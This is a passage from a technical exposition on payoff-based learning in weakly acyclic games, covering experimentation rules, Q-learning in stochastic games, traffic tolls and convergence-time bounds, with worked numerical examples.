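We cannot tell from the theorem which equilibrium the players will reach, but we often can from the trees. For the two hunters, leaving either equilibrium has resistance 2. From a current state in which one hunter's baseline is Stag and the other's is Hare, moving to either equilibrium has resistance 1. The minimum total resistance of a tree is 4 if its root is (Stag, Stag) or (Hare, Hare) and 5 if it is one of the mixed profiles, so both equilibria are stochastically stable. Counting the minimum-resistance trees, weighted by their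 probabilities, shows that the hunters spend half their time at each equilibrium as ε goes to 0. In Young's model with rare mistakes, by contrast, they nearly always hunt hares.

### Where the proof uses weak acyclicity

The proof uses weak acyclicity only for the second fact. Without it, the players may be unable to leave a sink component by single experiments, and the outcome depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Take the earlier example of a game that has a pure equilibrium but is not weakly acyclic, and let both players get $x$ at the equilibrium:

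| | Column L | Column C | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row T | x, x | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row M | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In the original game $x=9$. Single experiments only move the players around the four profiles at the lower right, but if they try T and L in the same period, both get 9 and stay. Escaping from the cycle therefore takes two experiments. Leaving the equilibrium takes three, because one player must experiment so that the other records a payoff of 0, and then both must experiment together. As ε goes to 0, the players spend nearly all their time at the equilibrium, even though the game is not weakly acyclic.

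Now let $x=1$. The profile (T,L) is still the only pure equilibrium, but it is now easier to leave than the cycle. If the row player tries M while the column player tries C, the row player gets 2 instead of 1 and adopts M, so leaving the equilibrium takes only two experiments. On the cycle, each player already gets 1 or 2, so neither gains from a joint visit to (T,L), and escaping takes three experiments. The players now spend nearly all their time on the cycle, and the smaller ε is, the less often they are at the equilibrium. In a weakly acyclic game, payoffs cannot have this effect, because players can escape any non-equilibrium profile by experimenting one at a time.

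### What "arbitrarily high probability" means

In full, the theorem has the following form. For every weakly acyclic game $G$ and every probability $p<1$, there is a threshold $\bar\varepsilon>0$ such that for every positive ε below $\bar\varepsilon$ there is a period $T$ with

$$\Pr[a(t)\text{ is a pure equilibrium of }G]\ge p\quad\text{for all } t\ge T.$$

The threshold for ε depends on the game and $p$, so the theorem does not provide a single ε that works for every $p$ or every game. $T$ depends on the game, $p$ and ε.

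Ten players with two actions each show how $p$ limits ε. Suppose that their baselines are at a strict equilibrium. Each player departs from it with probability ε/2, since half of the random picks land on the baseline action. Everyone stays with probability $(1-\varepsilon/2)^{10}$, and for this to be at least 0.99 we need

$$\varepsilon\le 2\left(1-0.99^{1/10}\right)\approx 0.002.$$

At this rate, each player tries the other action once in a thousand periods on average. If exactly one player departs from the equilibrium, play is no longer at an equilibrium, because the original one was strict. If two or more depart together, they might reach another equilibrium, but this happens less than once in 20,000 periods and barely changes the limit.

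A rate of 0.002 is necessary here but may not be sufficient, because the baselines are also sometimes away from equilibrium. If experiments were the only departures from equilibrium, the two hunters could use a rate of up to about 0.01 for $p=0.99$. But they also spend about ε/4 of all periods with one baseline at Stag and the other at Hare, which lowers the limit to about 0.008.

No positive experimentation rate ε is small enough for all games. If a game has $n$ players with two actions each and only one pure equilibrium, each player plays their part in it with probability at most 1 − ε/2, whatever their baseline. The probability of equilibrium is therefore at most $(1-\varepsilon/2)^n$. With ε = 0.002 and a thousand players, this is 37%. Payoff-based players may not know how many others there are, or the payoffs that determine how easily play leaves an equilibrium, so they cannot calculate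 how small the rate must be. The system's designer may know more, but the theorem gives no formula for it. Zhu and Martinez (2010), in *Distributed Coverage Games for Mobile Visual Sensor Networks*, remark that the relation between the experimentation rate and the probability of convergence is difficult to derive. A designer can choose a lower rate to be safer, but the players then take longer to find each improvement.

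### Constant and falling experimentation rates

With a constant ε, play cannot settle forever. In every period, the chance that some player departs from their baseline is at least a fixed positive number, so with probability 1 this happens infinitely often. The baselines may move too. With ε = 0.01, the hunters' baselines leave (Stag, Stag) about once every 20,000 periods spent there. Another payoff-based rule would not solve the problem in general, since Babichenko proved that no single rule of this kind makes play settle forever in almost all games with a pure equilibrium.

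If players' rate of experimentation falls too quickly, they may stop searching before they reach a pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose that two drivers start on opposite sides of the road and each independently experiments in period $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)^2$. With probability 1/4, neither ever experiments, and they block each other forever.

For safe experimentation, Marden and colleagues give conditions under which a falling rate $\varepsilon_t$ works. The rate must go to 0, but slowly enough that

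$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}\left[1-\frac{\varepsilon_\tau}{|A_1|}\cdots\frac{\varepsilon_\tau}{|A_n|}\right]=0.$$

The expression in brackets is an upper bound on the chance that the players miss the best profiles in period τ, so the condition ensures that they eventually find one. One suitable choice is $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/n}$. The chance of finding a best profile in period $t$ is then at least $1/t$ divided by the number of profiles, and these chances add up to infinity because the sum $1+1/2+1/3+\dots$ does.

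Under these conditions the baselines settle forever, and the probability that play is at a best equilibrium goes to 1, without anyone having to choose $p$ in advance. Play itself still does not settle. The sum of $\varepsilon_t^n$ must be infinite, and $\varepsilon_t$ is at least as large as $\varepsilon_t^n$, so the sum of the experimentation rates is infinite too. Independent events whose probabilities have an infinite sum keep happening, so the players keep departing from the equilibrium, at longer and longer intervals. The rate also falls very slowly in large groups. With ten players, $t^{-1/10}$ drops to 0.002 only after about $10^{27}$ periods.

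Marden and colleagues do not give corresponding conditions for simple experimentation. Zhu and Martinez prove a result of this kind for a different rule and a narrower class of games. In their model, camera-carrying robots move over a grid. Robots that can see the same square share its value equally, and the image processing each robot does reduces its payoff. This is a potential game in which a robot can move only to a neighbouring square, so at equilibrium no robot gains from any single move available to it. Unless it is experimenting, each robot returns to whichever of its last two actions gave the higher payoff.

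The proof uses rooted trees to show that, for a small constant rate, the robots spend most of their time at equilibria. It then shows that the rate can fall slowly enough for play to keep up with the changing long-run probabilities. The probability of equilibrium therefore goes to 1. With $N$ robots and a grid that takes at most $D$ moves to cross, the rate is

$$\varepsilon(t)=t^{-1/(N(D+1))}.$$

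For ten robots on a 10×10 grid, $D$ is 18 and the rate takes $10^{380}$ periods to fall to 1%, so the schedule that makes the proof work is too slow to use in practice.

### Learning by reinforcement

Players can also explore by keeping a probability for each action instead of a single baseline. Chasparis (2025) studies such a rule in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*. A player usually draws an action from their current probabilities but occasionally picks one uniformly at random. They then raise the probability of the action they used, by more if it gave a high payoff.

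In older versions of the rule, any action with a positive payoff becomes more likely each time a player uses it, so a player can get stuck on a poor action by repeating it. Chasparis adds an aspiration level, a slowly moving average of the player's past payoffs. An action whose payoff is below this level still becomes more likely, but by a smaller amount. For example, if a player has two equally likely actions, uses a step size of 0.1 and gets a payoff of 1, the probability of the chosen action rises from 50% to 55% when the aspiration level is 1 or lower. If the aspiration level is 2 and the player subtracts half of any shortfall from the reinforcement, the probability rises only to 52.5%.

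Chasparis proves that the stochastically stable states correspond to the pure equilibria in weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs if the step size and any noise in the payoffs are small enough. Earlier guarantees for reinforcement rules covered only narrower classes, such as potential and coordination games. As in simple experimentation, how small the step size and noise must be depends on the game, which the players do not know.

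## Noisy payoffs and games with changing states

Simple experimentation works because two players rarely experiment at the same time when ε is small. But payoffs can also vary for reasons unrelated to anyone's actions, as when an accident or a storm delays a commuter. Making experiments rarer does not remove this variation.

Suppose the two drivers again get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, but in each period a random shock raises or lowers each driver's payoff by 0.6, with equal probability. While both keep left, a driver's baseline payoff is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.6. A driver who tries the right gets −0.6 or 0.6. With probability 1/4, the baseline is 0.4 and the new payoff is 0.6, so the driver adopts Right. One experiment can therefore upset the equilibrium, while the convergence proof needed upsetting it to take at least two.

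If the baselines are on opposite sides and one driver tries to match the other, that driver adopts the change with probability 3/4. Experiments that end a match therefore succeed one-third as often as experiments that create one. A smaller ε slows both kinds of change equally, so the baselines match only three-quarters of the time as ε goes to 0.

### Sample experimentation

Marden and colleagues deal with noise by making players average many payoffs before they change their baselines. Their rule, sample experimentation, divides time into phases of $m$ periods.

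1. Each player keeps one baseline action for the whole phase. In each period, they use it with probability 1 − ε and otherwise pick one of their other actions at random.
2. At the end of the phase, the player works out the average payoff from each action. An action that the player never tried gets a score below every possible payoff.
3. The player lists the actions whose average beat the baseline's by at least δ, the tolerance.
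4. If the list is empty, the player keeps the baseline. Otherwise, they keep it with probability ω, the inertia, and with probability 1 − ω they switch to a random action from the list.

With ε = 0.01 and $m$ = 10,000, each driver tries the other side of the road about 100 times per phase. The random error in the average is then typically 0.06, while the true difference between matching and not matching is 1.

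The convergence theorem assumes that payoffs lie between −1/2 and 1/2, which only requires rescaling them. Let α be a positive number smaller than any difference between two unequal payoffs of the same player. Choose any probability $p<1$, any δ between 0 and α, any ω strictly between 0 and 1, and an experimentation rate that satisfies

$$0<1-(1-\varepsilon)^n<\min\left\{\frac{\alpha-\delta}{4},\ \frac{\delta}{4},\ 1-p\right\}.$$

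In every weakly acyclic game with $n$ players, if $m$ is large enough, play is at a pure equilibrium with probability at least $p$ in every sufficiently late period. Marden and colleagues prove this first for exact payoffs and then for payoffs with random errors that are independent across periods and have mean zero.

The middle expression, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, is the probability that at least one player experiments in a given period. Keeping it below $1-p$ ensures that everyone uses their baseline action often enough. The other two limits keep the comparisons between actions accurate. While a player samples an action, the others occasionally leave their baselines, which distorts the action's average payoff. The distortion is at most the probability that they do so, because payoffs differ by at most 1. Chance adds a further error, which a long enough phase makes as small as necessary. The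 limits and the long phase keep each average within both δ/2 and (α − δ)/2 of the payoff the action would give if nobody else experimented.

An action that is no better than the baseline then cannot appear better by δ or more, because the errors in the two averages add up to less than δ. A true better reply gains more than α, and the errors can reduce the observed gain by less than α − δ, so the player sees an improvement of more than δ.

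If the phases are long, the players therefore nearly always list exactly their true better replies. From one phase to the next, their baselines follow the random rule with inertia, which is sure to reach an equilibrium in a weakly acyclic game. A sampling error may occasionally move the players away from equilibrium. As the phases get longer, these errors become rarer, but the chance of returning to equilibrium within the next few phases does not fall, so the share of phases away from equilibrium goes to 0.

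Setting δ = α/2 allows the highest experimentation rate ε. For the two drivers, α can be just below 1, so the first two limits on ε are about 1/8 and the third is the strictest. For $p=0.99$, ε must be below about 0.005. In games with many players or small payoff differences, the condition is much harder to meet.

### A thousand drivers

Marden and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers crossing a small road network. An upper and a lower route each consist of two roads, and a middle road joins their midpoints. The delay on each road depends on the number of cars $k$ that use it:

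| Road | Delay |
|---|---|
| Upper left | k/1000 |
| Upper right | 1 |
| Lower left | 1 |
| Lower right | k/1000 |
| Middle | 0 |

Each driver has four routes. When the drivers used simple experimentation with ε = 0.25% and no noise, nearly all of them ended up on the route made up of the upper-left, middle and lower-right roads within 10,000 periods. If everyone takes this route, each driver has a delay of 2 and the total delay is 2,000.

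This Nash equilibrium would be unique if traffic were a continuous flow, but it is not unique for 1,000 separate cars, although the paper says it is. Since the middle road has no delay, each driver makes two independent choices, one for each half of the journey. In the first half, the upper-left road has a delay of 1 when everyone uses it, the same as the lower-left road. A driver alone on the lower-left road would therefore gain nothing by moving back. If two drivers were there, either could move back and have a delay of 0.999. The same holds for the second half.

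A profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when at most one driver avoids the upper-left road and at most one avoids the lower-right road. Each half of the journey allows 1,001 possibilities, so the game has 1,001² = 1,002,001 pure equilibria, none of them strict. The total delay is between 1,998 and 2,000 in every one, so the mistake has little effect on the traffic forecast.

It is harder to say what the simulation shows about the convergence theorems. At ε = 0.25%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 players experiments in a given period is

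$$1-(1-0.0025)^{1000}\approx 0.92.$$

The theorem for sample experimentation requires this number to be below $1-p$, so it could guarantee equilibrium with a probability of at most 8%. Simple experimentation has no explicit condition, but it has the same difficulty. Even if all the baselines are on the popular route, so many drivers try other routes that play is at one of the million equilibria in only about half of all periods. The simulation shows that the crowd as a whole stays close to equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the drivers reach one with high probability.

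In another run, each driver's payoff included random errors with a variance of 0.1. Marden and colleagues compared simple experimentation with sample experimentation, using $m$ = 500,000, δ = 0.002 and ω = 0.85 for the latter. Most drivers chose the popular route under both rules, but noise disturbed the traffic more under simple experimentation. The sampling drivers needed far more experience, and their results cover about 60 phases, or 30 million journeys per driver.

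These settings break the theorem's conditions in another way. Delays change in steps of 0.001, so α must be below 0.001, but δ is 0.002. A driver would therefore ignore a possible saving of 0.001. If we rescale the payoffs and choose the best δ, the condition requires each driver to experiment at most about once in 16 million periods.

The phases are also too short for such a small tolerance. A driver tries each alternative route about 417 times per phase, which leaves a typical error of about 0.015 in that route's average, nearly eight times δ. Drivers at equilibrium will therefore often believe that they have found a better route. Congestion limits the effect of these mistakes. If 100 drivers leave the upper-left road, its delay falls by 0.1, which gives the remaining drivers a clear reason to stay and those who left a clear reason to return. The same sampling errors could do more harm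 in a game without this correction.

### Tolls

The drivers would save time if half took the upper route and half the lower. Each would then have a delay of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, for a total of 1,500. Closing the middle road would produce this split, even though that road is free and has no delay. This is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey longer.

Marden and colleagues achieve the same total delay with tolls. If $c_r(k)$ is the delay on road $r$ with $k$ cars, each driver there pays

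$$t_r(k)=(k-1)\,[c_r(k)-c_r(k-1)],$$

which is the extra delay that the driver causes for the other $k-1$. When a driver joins a road and brings the number of cars to $k$, the total delay on it rises by

$$k\,c_r(k)-(k-1)\,c_r(k-1)=c_r(k)+t_r(k),$$

exactly what the driver pays in time and money. Every better reply therefore lowers the total delay, so the game with tolls is an exact potential game, and the profiles with the lowest total delay are equilibria.

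In the example, the toll is (k − 1)/1000 on the upper-left and lower-right roads and 0 elsewhere. Under simple experimentation, about 500 drivers used each of the four outer roads, and the total delay fell to about 1,500. The middle road also carried about 500 cars, though this number fluctuated more. We would expect this if drivers chose the two halves of the trip independently, since half of them would then cross between the upper and lower routes. Crossing does not affect the total delay.

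In this network, tolls rule out worse equilibria, because at every equilibrium exactly 500 cars use each road that can become congested. Marden and colleagues point out that tolls do not do this in every network. Whoever sets the tolls must know the delay functions, even though the drivers need not. The drivers gain only if they get the toll money back in some form, because a driver on the upper route now has a delay of 1.5 and pays about 0.5, which adds up to the original 2.

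### Reinforcement with small errors

The proof for sample experimentation assumes that all players start and end their phases together. Chasparis objects that synchronising the phases makes learning partly centralised. The reinforcement rule with aspiration levels needs no phases, and a single misleading payoff changes a player's action probabilities only slightly.

Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s list of action probabilities, and let $e$ be the list that gives probability 1 to the action just used. With step size $s$, the player moves from $x_i$ to

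$$x_i+s\,\phi\,(e-x_i).$$

If the payoff $u$ is at least the aspiration level $\rho$, then $\phi=u$. Otherwise $\phi$ is the larger of $u-\zeta(\rho-u)$ and a small positive floor $h$, where $\zeta$ scales the penalty for falling short of $\rho$.

All payoffs must be positive, so that playing an action never makes a player less likely to play it again. A designer who knows the lowest possible payoff can ensure this by adding a constant to every payoff, which leaves all better replies unchanged. But the constant does change how the players learn, because the size of each adjustment depends on the level of the payoff as well as on whether it is an improvement.

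A player who has settled on one action can adopt another only by drawing it repeatedly while its probability is still low. Chasparis shows that the chance of this is roughly $e^{-\eta/(su)}$ if the new action is a better reply with payoff $u$, and $e^{-\eta/(sh)}$ if it is worse, where $\eta$ is about 1.6. Since $h$ is much smaller than $u$, players are far less likely to adopt worse replies. Play therefore reaches an equilibrium much more easily than it leaves one, because only leaving requires a worse reply.

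The convergence theorem for this rule applies in the limit as random tries become rare and then $s$ and $h$ become small. It also assumes that a player who unilaterally deviates from an equilibrium to a non-equilibrium profile gets a lower payoff. The theorem allows only small, bounded payoff errors, while sample experimentation can handle large ones if its phases are long enough.

Chasparis tested the rule on two hunters with these payoffs:

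| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

Theory predicts that the hunters spend nearly all their time at (Hare, Hare) under the older rule without aspirations, and at (Stag, Stag) with aspirations. If the hunters' actions differ, one of them can complete a stag hunt and get 5, or the other can complete a hare hunt and get 4. Under the approximation with $s=0.06$, they are about four times as likely to settle on the stag hunt as on the hare hunt, and this ratio grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. In the simulations, the share of periods at (Stag, Stag) rose towards 1 with aspirations and stayed small without them, whether or not payoffs were noisy.

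The simulations may have worked partly because both hunters sometimes tried Stag at the same time, which the theorem leaves out. With the settings used, $s=0.06$ and $h=0.04$, the approximation gives a chance below $10^{-290}$ that one hunter's try starts a move away from (Hare, Hare). But each hunter picked a random action in 4% of periods, so both would try Stag together about once in 2,500 periods. Each would then get 5, more than they were used to, and raise their probability of playing Stag to about 30%. A few more joint successes would be enough to make the switch. In the theorem's limit, random tries are so rare that they never coincide.

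### When actions change the state

So far, the players have faced the same game in every period. In a stochastic game, they share a state that their actions can change, such as the size of a fish stock. In each period, the players see the state and choose actions. The state and the actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A player must therefore consider how an action affects both the current payoff and the next state.

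*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) extends weak acyclicity to these games by treating each policy as a single action, much as plans were treated as actions in games played in turns. A policy specifies one action for each state, so a player with three actions in each of ten states has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ policies. Each player wants to maximise the expected sum of their payoffs, with a payoff $t$ periods ahead weighted by $\beta^t$ for some discount factor $\beta$ below 1.

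If the other players' policies stay fixed, a player faces a one-person planning problem, and some policy is best from every starting state. Along a best-reply path, one player at a time switches to such a policy, and each switch raises that player's expected discounted payoff from at least one state. The game is best-reply weakly acyclic if, from every profile of policies, some best-reply path leads to a pure equilibrium. All games in which the players share their payoffs and discount factor have this property.

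One example is a prisoner's dilemma with a state. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. The state is "good" if both cooperated in the last period and "bad" otherwise, except that with probability γ the two are switched. In a single period, defecting is better whatever the other player does. In the stochastic game, there can be a second equilibrium in which both players cooperate in the good state and defect in the bad one.

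Defecting in the good state gains 1 today but lowers the chance of a good state tomorrow by $1-2\gamma$. If both players otherwise follow the cooperative policy, starting in the good state is worth $1/(1-\beta(1-2\gamma))$ more than starting in the bad one. Comparing today's gain with tomorrow's loss shows that cooperation is an equilibrium exactly when

$$\beta(1-2\gamma)\ge \tfrac12.$$

With γ = 0.1, this requires a discount factor of at least 0.625. Arslan and Yüksel report that, when the players are patient enough and errors are rare enough, a best-reply path leads from each of the 16 policy profiles to one of the two equilibria.

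### Decentralised Q-learning

The players in Arslan and Yüksel's model see the state, their own actions and their own payoffs. They do not know how the state changes, and may not even know that other players exist. They use Q-learning, a standard method for a single learner. For each state $x$ and action $a$, the player keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the discounted payoff from using $a$ now and the best actions afterwards. After receiving payoff $u$ and seeing the next state $x'$, the player changes the estimate to

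$$(1-\theta)\,Q(x,a)+\theta\left[u+\beta\max_{b}Q(x',b)\right],$$

where θ is the learning rate. If the old estimate is 5, the payoff is 1, the best estimate for the next state is 6, θ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, then the term in brackets is 6.4 and the new estimate is 5.14.

These estimates become exact if learning rates fall suitably, every state and action is visited often enough, and nobody else changes policy. If everyone keeps learning and changing policy, each player's environment keeps changing too, and play can oscillate forever. Arslan and Yüksel therefore use exploration phases like those of sample experimentation. During a phase, each player keeps a baseline policy, experiments occasionally and updates the estimates. At the end, the player keeps the policy if it is within a tolerance δ of the best in every state. Otherwise, the player either keeps it with some probability (inertia) or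 switches to a randomly chosen policy that meets this standard.

The theorem assumes that the game is best-reply weakly acyclic, that suitable actions can lead from any state to any other, and that the tolerance and experimentation rates are positive but small enough for the game. It gives three guarantees, depending on the lengths of the phases:

| Phase lengths | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Constant and long enough | In every late enough phase, the baseline policies are an equilibrium with probability at least p, for any chosen p below 1 |
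| Growing without limit | The probability that the baseline policies are an equilibrium goes to 1 |
| Growing fast enough | With probability 1, the baseline policies settle at one equilibrium forever |

With phases of constant length, a learning error can always take the players out of equilibrium. Suppose that in each block of phases the chance of such an error is at most 0.001, and that players away from equilibrium reach one with probability at least 0.1. In the long run, they are at equilibrium at the end of at least about 99% of blocks. If the phases grow fast enough, the error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the players make only finitely many errors. After the last error, their baselines follow the best-reply rule with inertia exactly and eventually settle at an equilibrium.

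The baseline policies settle, but the players' actions continue to depart from equilibrium because the players keep experimenting at a fixed rate. The required phase lengths also depend on the game. The result is therefore compatible with Babichenko's impossibility theorem.

Arslan and Yüksel simulated the prisoner's dilemma with 10% experimentation and an inertia of 0.5. The players made 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 possible starting profiles. In parallel, Arslan and Yüksel ran a second process that used exact best replies.

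| Periods per phase | Share of updates at equilibrium | Share of updates when both processes had the same policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

With 1,000 periods per phase, the learners were nearly always at an equilibrium, but often a different one from the players who used exact best replies. So phases long enough to find some equilibrium may be too short to reproduce the path of exact best replies. The paper gives the error rate γ as 0.3, but the simulation probably used a lower rate. At 0.3, cooperation cannot be an equilibrium for any discount factor below 1, yet the results suggest that the game had more than one equilibrium.

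Players who switch only to best replies can still get stuck in a cycle, as they would in the 3×3 game of Marden and colleagues, which is a stochastic game with only one state. Arslan and Yüksel therefore offer a second algorithm, in which each player compares the baseline policy with one randomly chosen policy per phase. The player may adopt the new policy if it appears at least as good from every state and clearly better from some state. This requires two sets of estimates instead of one, but all three guarantees hold in every stochastic game that is weakly acyclic under better replies.

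Neither algorithm ensures that players with common interests reach the best equilibrium, as *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out. That paper adds a memory of past performance and a random search over policies, which lead teams to the best joint policy and preserve convergence in weakly acyclic games.

### Learning without a common clock

Common phases are hard to arrange when players do not know that the others exist. Marden and colleagues argued informally that sample experimentation does not need common phases, because inertia means there is always some chance that all players keep their baselines unchanged long enough for each to compare their own actions accurately.

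*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) finds two gaps in this argument. First, inertia can make players likely to stay at an equilibrium, but it also makes them slower to reach one. The time they spend there depends on the ratio of these two effects, which the informal argument does not establish. Second, if a player's learning rate falls during a phase and another player then changes policy, the first player's estimates still give heavy weight to payoffs earned against the old policy, and correcting them may take a long time.

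Keeping the learning rate constant solves this, because old information then fades at a steady rate, as in the drones' records of each other's choices. Inertia gives the players time to correct their estimates before someone changes policy again.

Each player may then choose their own phase lengths, which may vary. The proof requires only that every phase lasts at least $T$ periods and at most $RT$, for some fixed $R$. Without the upper limit, a player with short phases could change policy repeatedly while another was still learning. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that in best-reply weakly acyclic games, with suitable parameters, the players' policies are at equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired.

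This matches the guarantee for constant phases with a common clock, but it is weaker than a guarantee that the baseline policies eventually stop changing. With a constant learning rate, the randomness in payoffs and states never averages out completely, so the players always have some chance of mistaking a worse policy for a better one.

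## How long convergence takes

Almost-sure convergence does not limit how long convergence takes, and a guarantee for "every late enough period" may take effect too late to be useful. For example, drones that are certain to settle on their targets eventually may run out of battery first.

For the random rule with inertia, the convergence proof does contain an explicit limit. After $m$ blocks of $|A|$ periods each, the probability that play is still away from equilibrium is at most $(1-\eta^{|A|})^m$, where $|A|$ is the number of profiles and η is a lower bound on the probability of making one particular move. With λ = 1/2, the numbers are as follows:

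| | Two drivers | Ten players with two actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 4 | 1,024 |
| η | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |
| Bound on the chance of success in one block | 1/256 | About $3\times10^{-3083}$ |
| Periods until the bound on failure drops below 1% | 4,708 | About $10^{3086}$ |

The drivers actually need only seven periods to bring the chance of failure below 1%. Raising the inertia to 0.9 for the ten players lowers the last figure to about $10^{1449}$, which is still too large to be useful.

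How long ten players take to converge depends on the game. If each player has one action that is always better, they converge in fewer than five periods on average with λ = 1/2, even if all start with the wrong one. The bound is far too high mainly because it allows for a path of over a thousand moves when ten are enough. Using blocks of ten periods corrects this but still gives a bound of about $10^{31}$ periods on the average, because it includes the probability of only one order of moves, and any order works here.

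Apt and Simon find a similar gap for someone searching the better-reply paths from a given profile. If each player has at most one better reply at any profile, their bound for $n$ players with $k$ actions each is of order $n^{k^n}$ steps, or $10^{1024}$ for ten players with two actions each. The bound drops to order $k^n$, or 1,024 steps, if the searcher knows a rule for choosing who moves next that guarantees every path ends.

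### A short path that is hard to follow

Weak acyclicity alone does not make random play fast, even when the path to equilibrium is short. In the following game, two players climb a ladder together:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
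| Row 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (4,4). From (0,1), seven better replies lead there:

$$(0,1)\to(1,1)\to(1,2)\to(2,2)\to(2,3)\to(3,3)\to(3,4)\to(4,4).$$

At each of the four profiles from (1,2) to (3,3), the row player can also gain by dropping to row 0. The column player then returns to column 1, and the climb starts again. If we pick a better reply at random each time, a climb succeeds with probability $1/2^4 = 1/16$.

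We can extend the ladder by repeating the middle steps. With 13 rows and 12 columns, the shortest path from (0,1) has 23 moves, but a climb now has 20 chances to fail. The players need $2^{20}$ climbs on average, or about a million.

In a potential game of this size, two players who take turns choosing best replies reach an equilibrium within 25 moves. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) explain why in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*. After one player moves to an action, the other's best reply brings the potential to the highest value possible with that action. Every later move raises the potential further, so the first player can never move to that action again.

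Any upper bound on the time random better replies take in all weakly acyclic games must therefore be at least as large as the time they take on the ladder. Chasparis's 2025 theorem on reinforcement learning in weakly acyclic games does not give the number of periods needed for convergence.

### The cost of rare experiments

Payoff-based players face a further delay because they have to discover each better reply by experiment. Under simple experimentation, player $i$ tries a particular action with probability $\varepsilon/|A_i|$ in each period. If that is the only useful experiment, the players wait about $|A_i|/\varepsilon$ periods for it, and slightly longer for a period in which nobody else experiments. The table shows what a smaller ε gains and costs for ten players with two actions each:

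| ε | Probability that everyone plays their baseline action | Average wait for one particular player to try the other action alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 32 periods |
| 0.02 | 90% | 109 periods |
| 0.002 | 99% | 1,009 periods |
| 0.0002 | 99.9% | 10,009 periods |

More generally, if $n$ players have $k$ actions each and experiments may disturb at most a small share $q$ of periods, the wait for one particular experiment is about $n(k-1)/q$ periods. Making disturbances ten times rarer therefore makes each step towards equilibrium take ten times as long.

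In the 3×3 game where best replies don't lead to the equilibrium, informed players using the random rule with λ = 1/2 need about 35 periods on average to reach it from the farthest profile, (D,C). Payoff-based players need about 4,500 periods with ε = 0.01 and about 45,000 with ε = 0.001. With ε = 0.01, each particular experiment takes about 300 periods to happen, and the players usually go round the cycle several times before they leave it.

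Weak acyclicity limits this delay because experiments by one player at a time are always enough to reach an equilibrium. For a given weakly acyclic game, the average time to a first equilibrium therefore grows only in proportion to 1/ε when ε is small. In the game that has a pure equilibrium paying 9 to each player but is not weakly acyclic, both players must try the right action in the same period to leave the cycle. This takes about $9/\varepsilon^2$ periods on average, or 90,000 for ε = 0.01 and nine million for ε = 0.001.

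Noise also slows convergence. The noisy traffic simulation used sample experimentation with phases of 500,000 periods. At that length, a path of five successive moves takes at least five phases, or 2.5 million periods.

### Games with no short path

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) prove in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* that some congestion games have profiles from which even the shortest better-reply path to an equilibrium is exponentially long in the size of the game's description. These games are acyclic, so players who make better replies one at a time are sure to reach an equilibrium, but possibly not within any practical time.

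A simple kind of congestion game shows where such long paths can come from. Each player joins one of two teams, and certain groups of three players have a penalty that each member incurs if all three join the same team. The total penalty, counting each group once, falls whenever a player makes a better reply. If penalties are whole numbers, it falls by at least 1 each time, so small penalties guarantee a short path. But a penalty of a trillion takes only 13 digits to write down, so a game with a short description can allow a very large number of small improvements.

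Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar also ask whether a computer that knows the whole game could find an equilibrium some other way. They use PLS, a class of search problems where the task is to find a solution with no better neighbour. In these problems, a computer can quickly check whether a given solution has a better neighbour and, if so, find one. A problem is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description.

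They prove that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in three kinds of congestion games:

- general congestion games;
- games in which all players choose from the same list of resource combinations;
- road networks in which players may have different starting points and destinations.

If all players in a road network share the same starting point and destination, there is a fast method for finding an equilibrium. It replaces each road with $n$ parallel lanes that carry one car each, and gives the lanes delays equal to the road's delay with one car, two cars and so on. Sending all $n$ cars through this network with the smallest total lane delay minimises Rosenthal's potential (written in terms of delays), so the result is an equilibrium. A planner can use this method, but drivers who know only their own delays cannot.

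Whether accepting an approximate equilibrium speeds convergence depends on what counts as approximate. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and players move only when they gain at least δ. In an exact potential game with $n$ players, changing one player's action changes the potential by at most 1, so the potential differs by at most $n$ between any two profiles. Each move raises it by at least δ, so play stops after at most $n/\delta$ moves. For ten players and δ = 0.01, this is 1,000 moves. Babichenko and Rubinstein report this rate for best replies.

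The argument fails for the ladder, even though every better reply there raises the player's payoff by at least 1/2 when payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A weak potential does not have to rise whenever a player gains, so a minimum gain does not limit the number of moves.

Ruling out relative improvements is harder, even in congestion games. Skopalik and Vöcking (2008) prove in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* that it is PLS-complete to find a profile where no player can cut their delay by some chosen factor, such as two. This is consistent with the $n/\delta$ limit, because halving a delay that is tiny compared with the largest one gains almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

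### How much the players must tell each other

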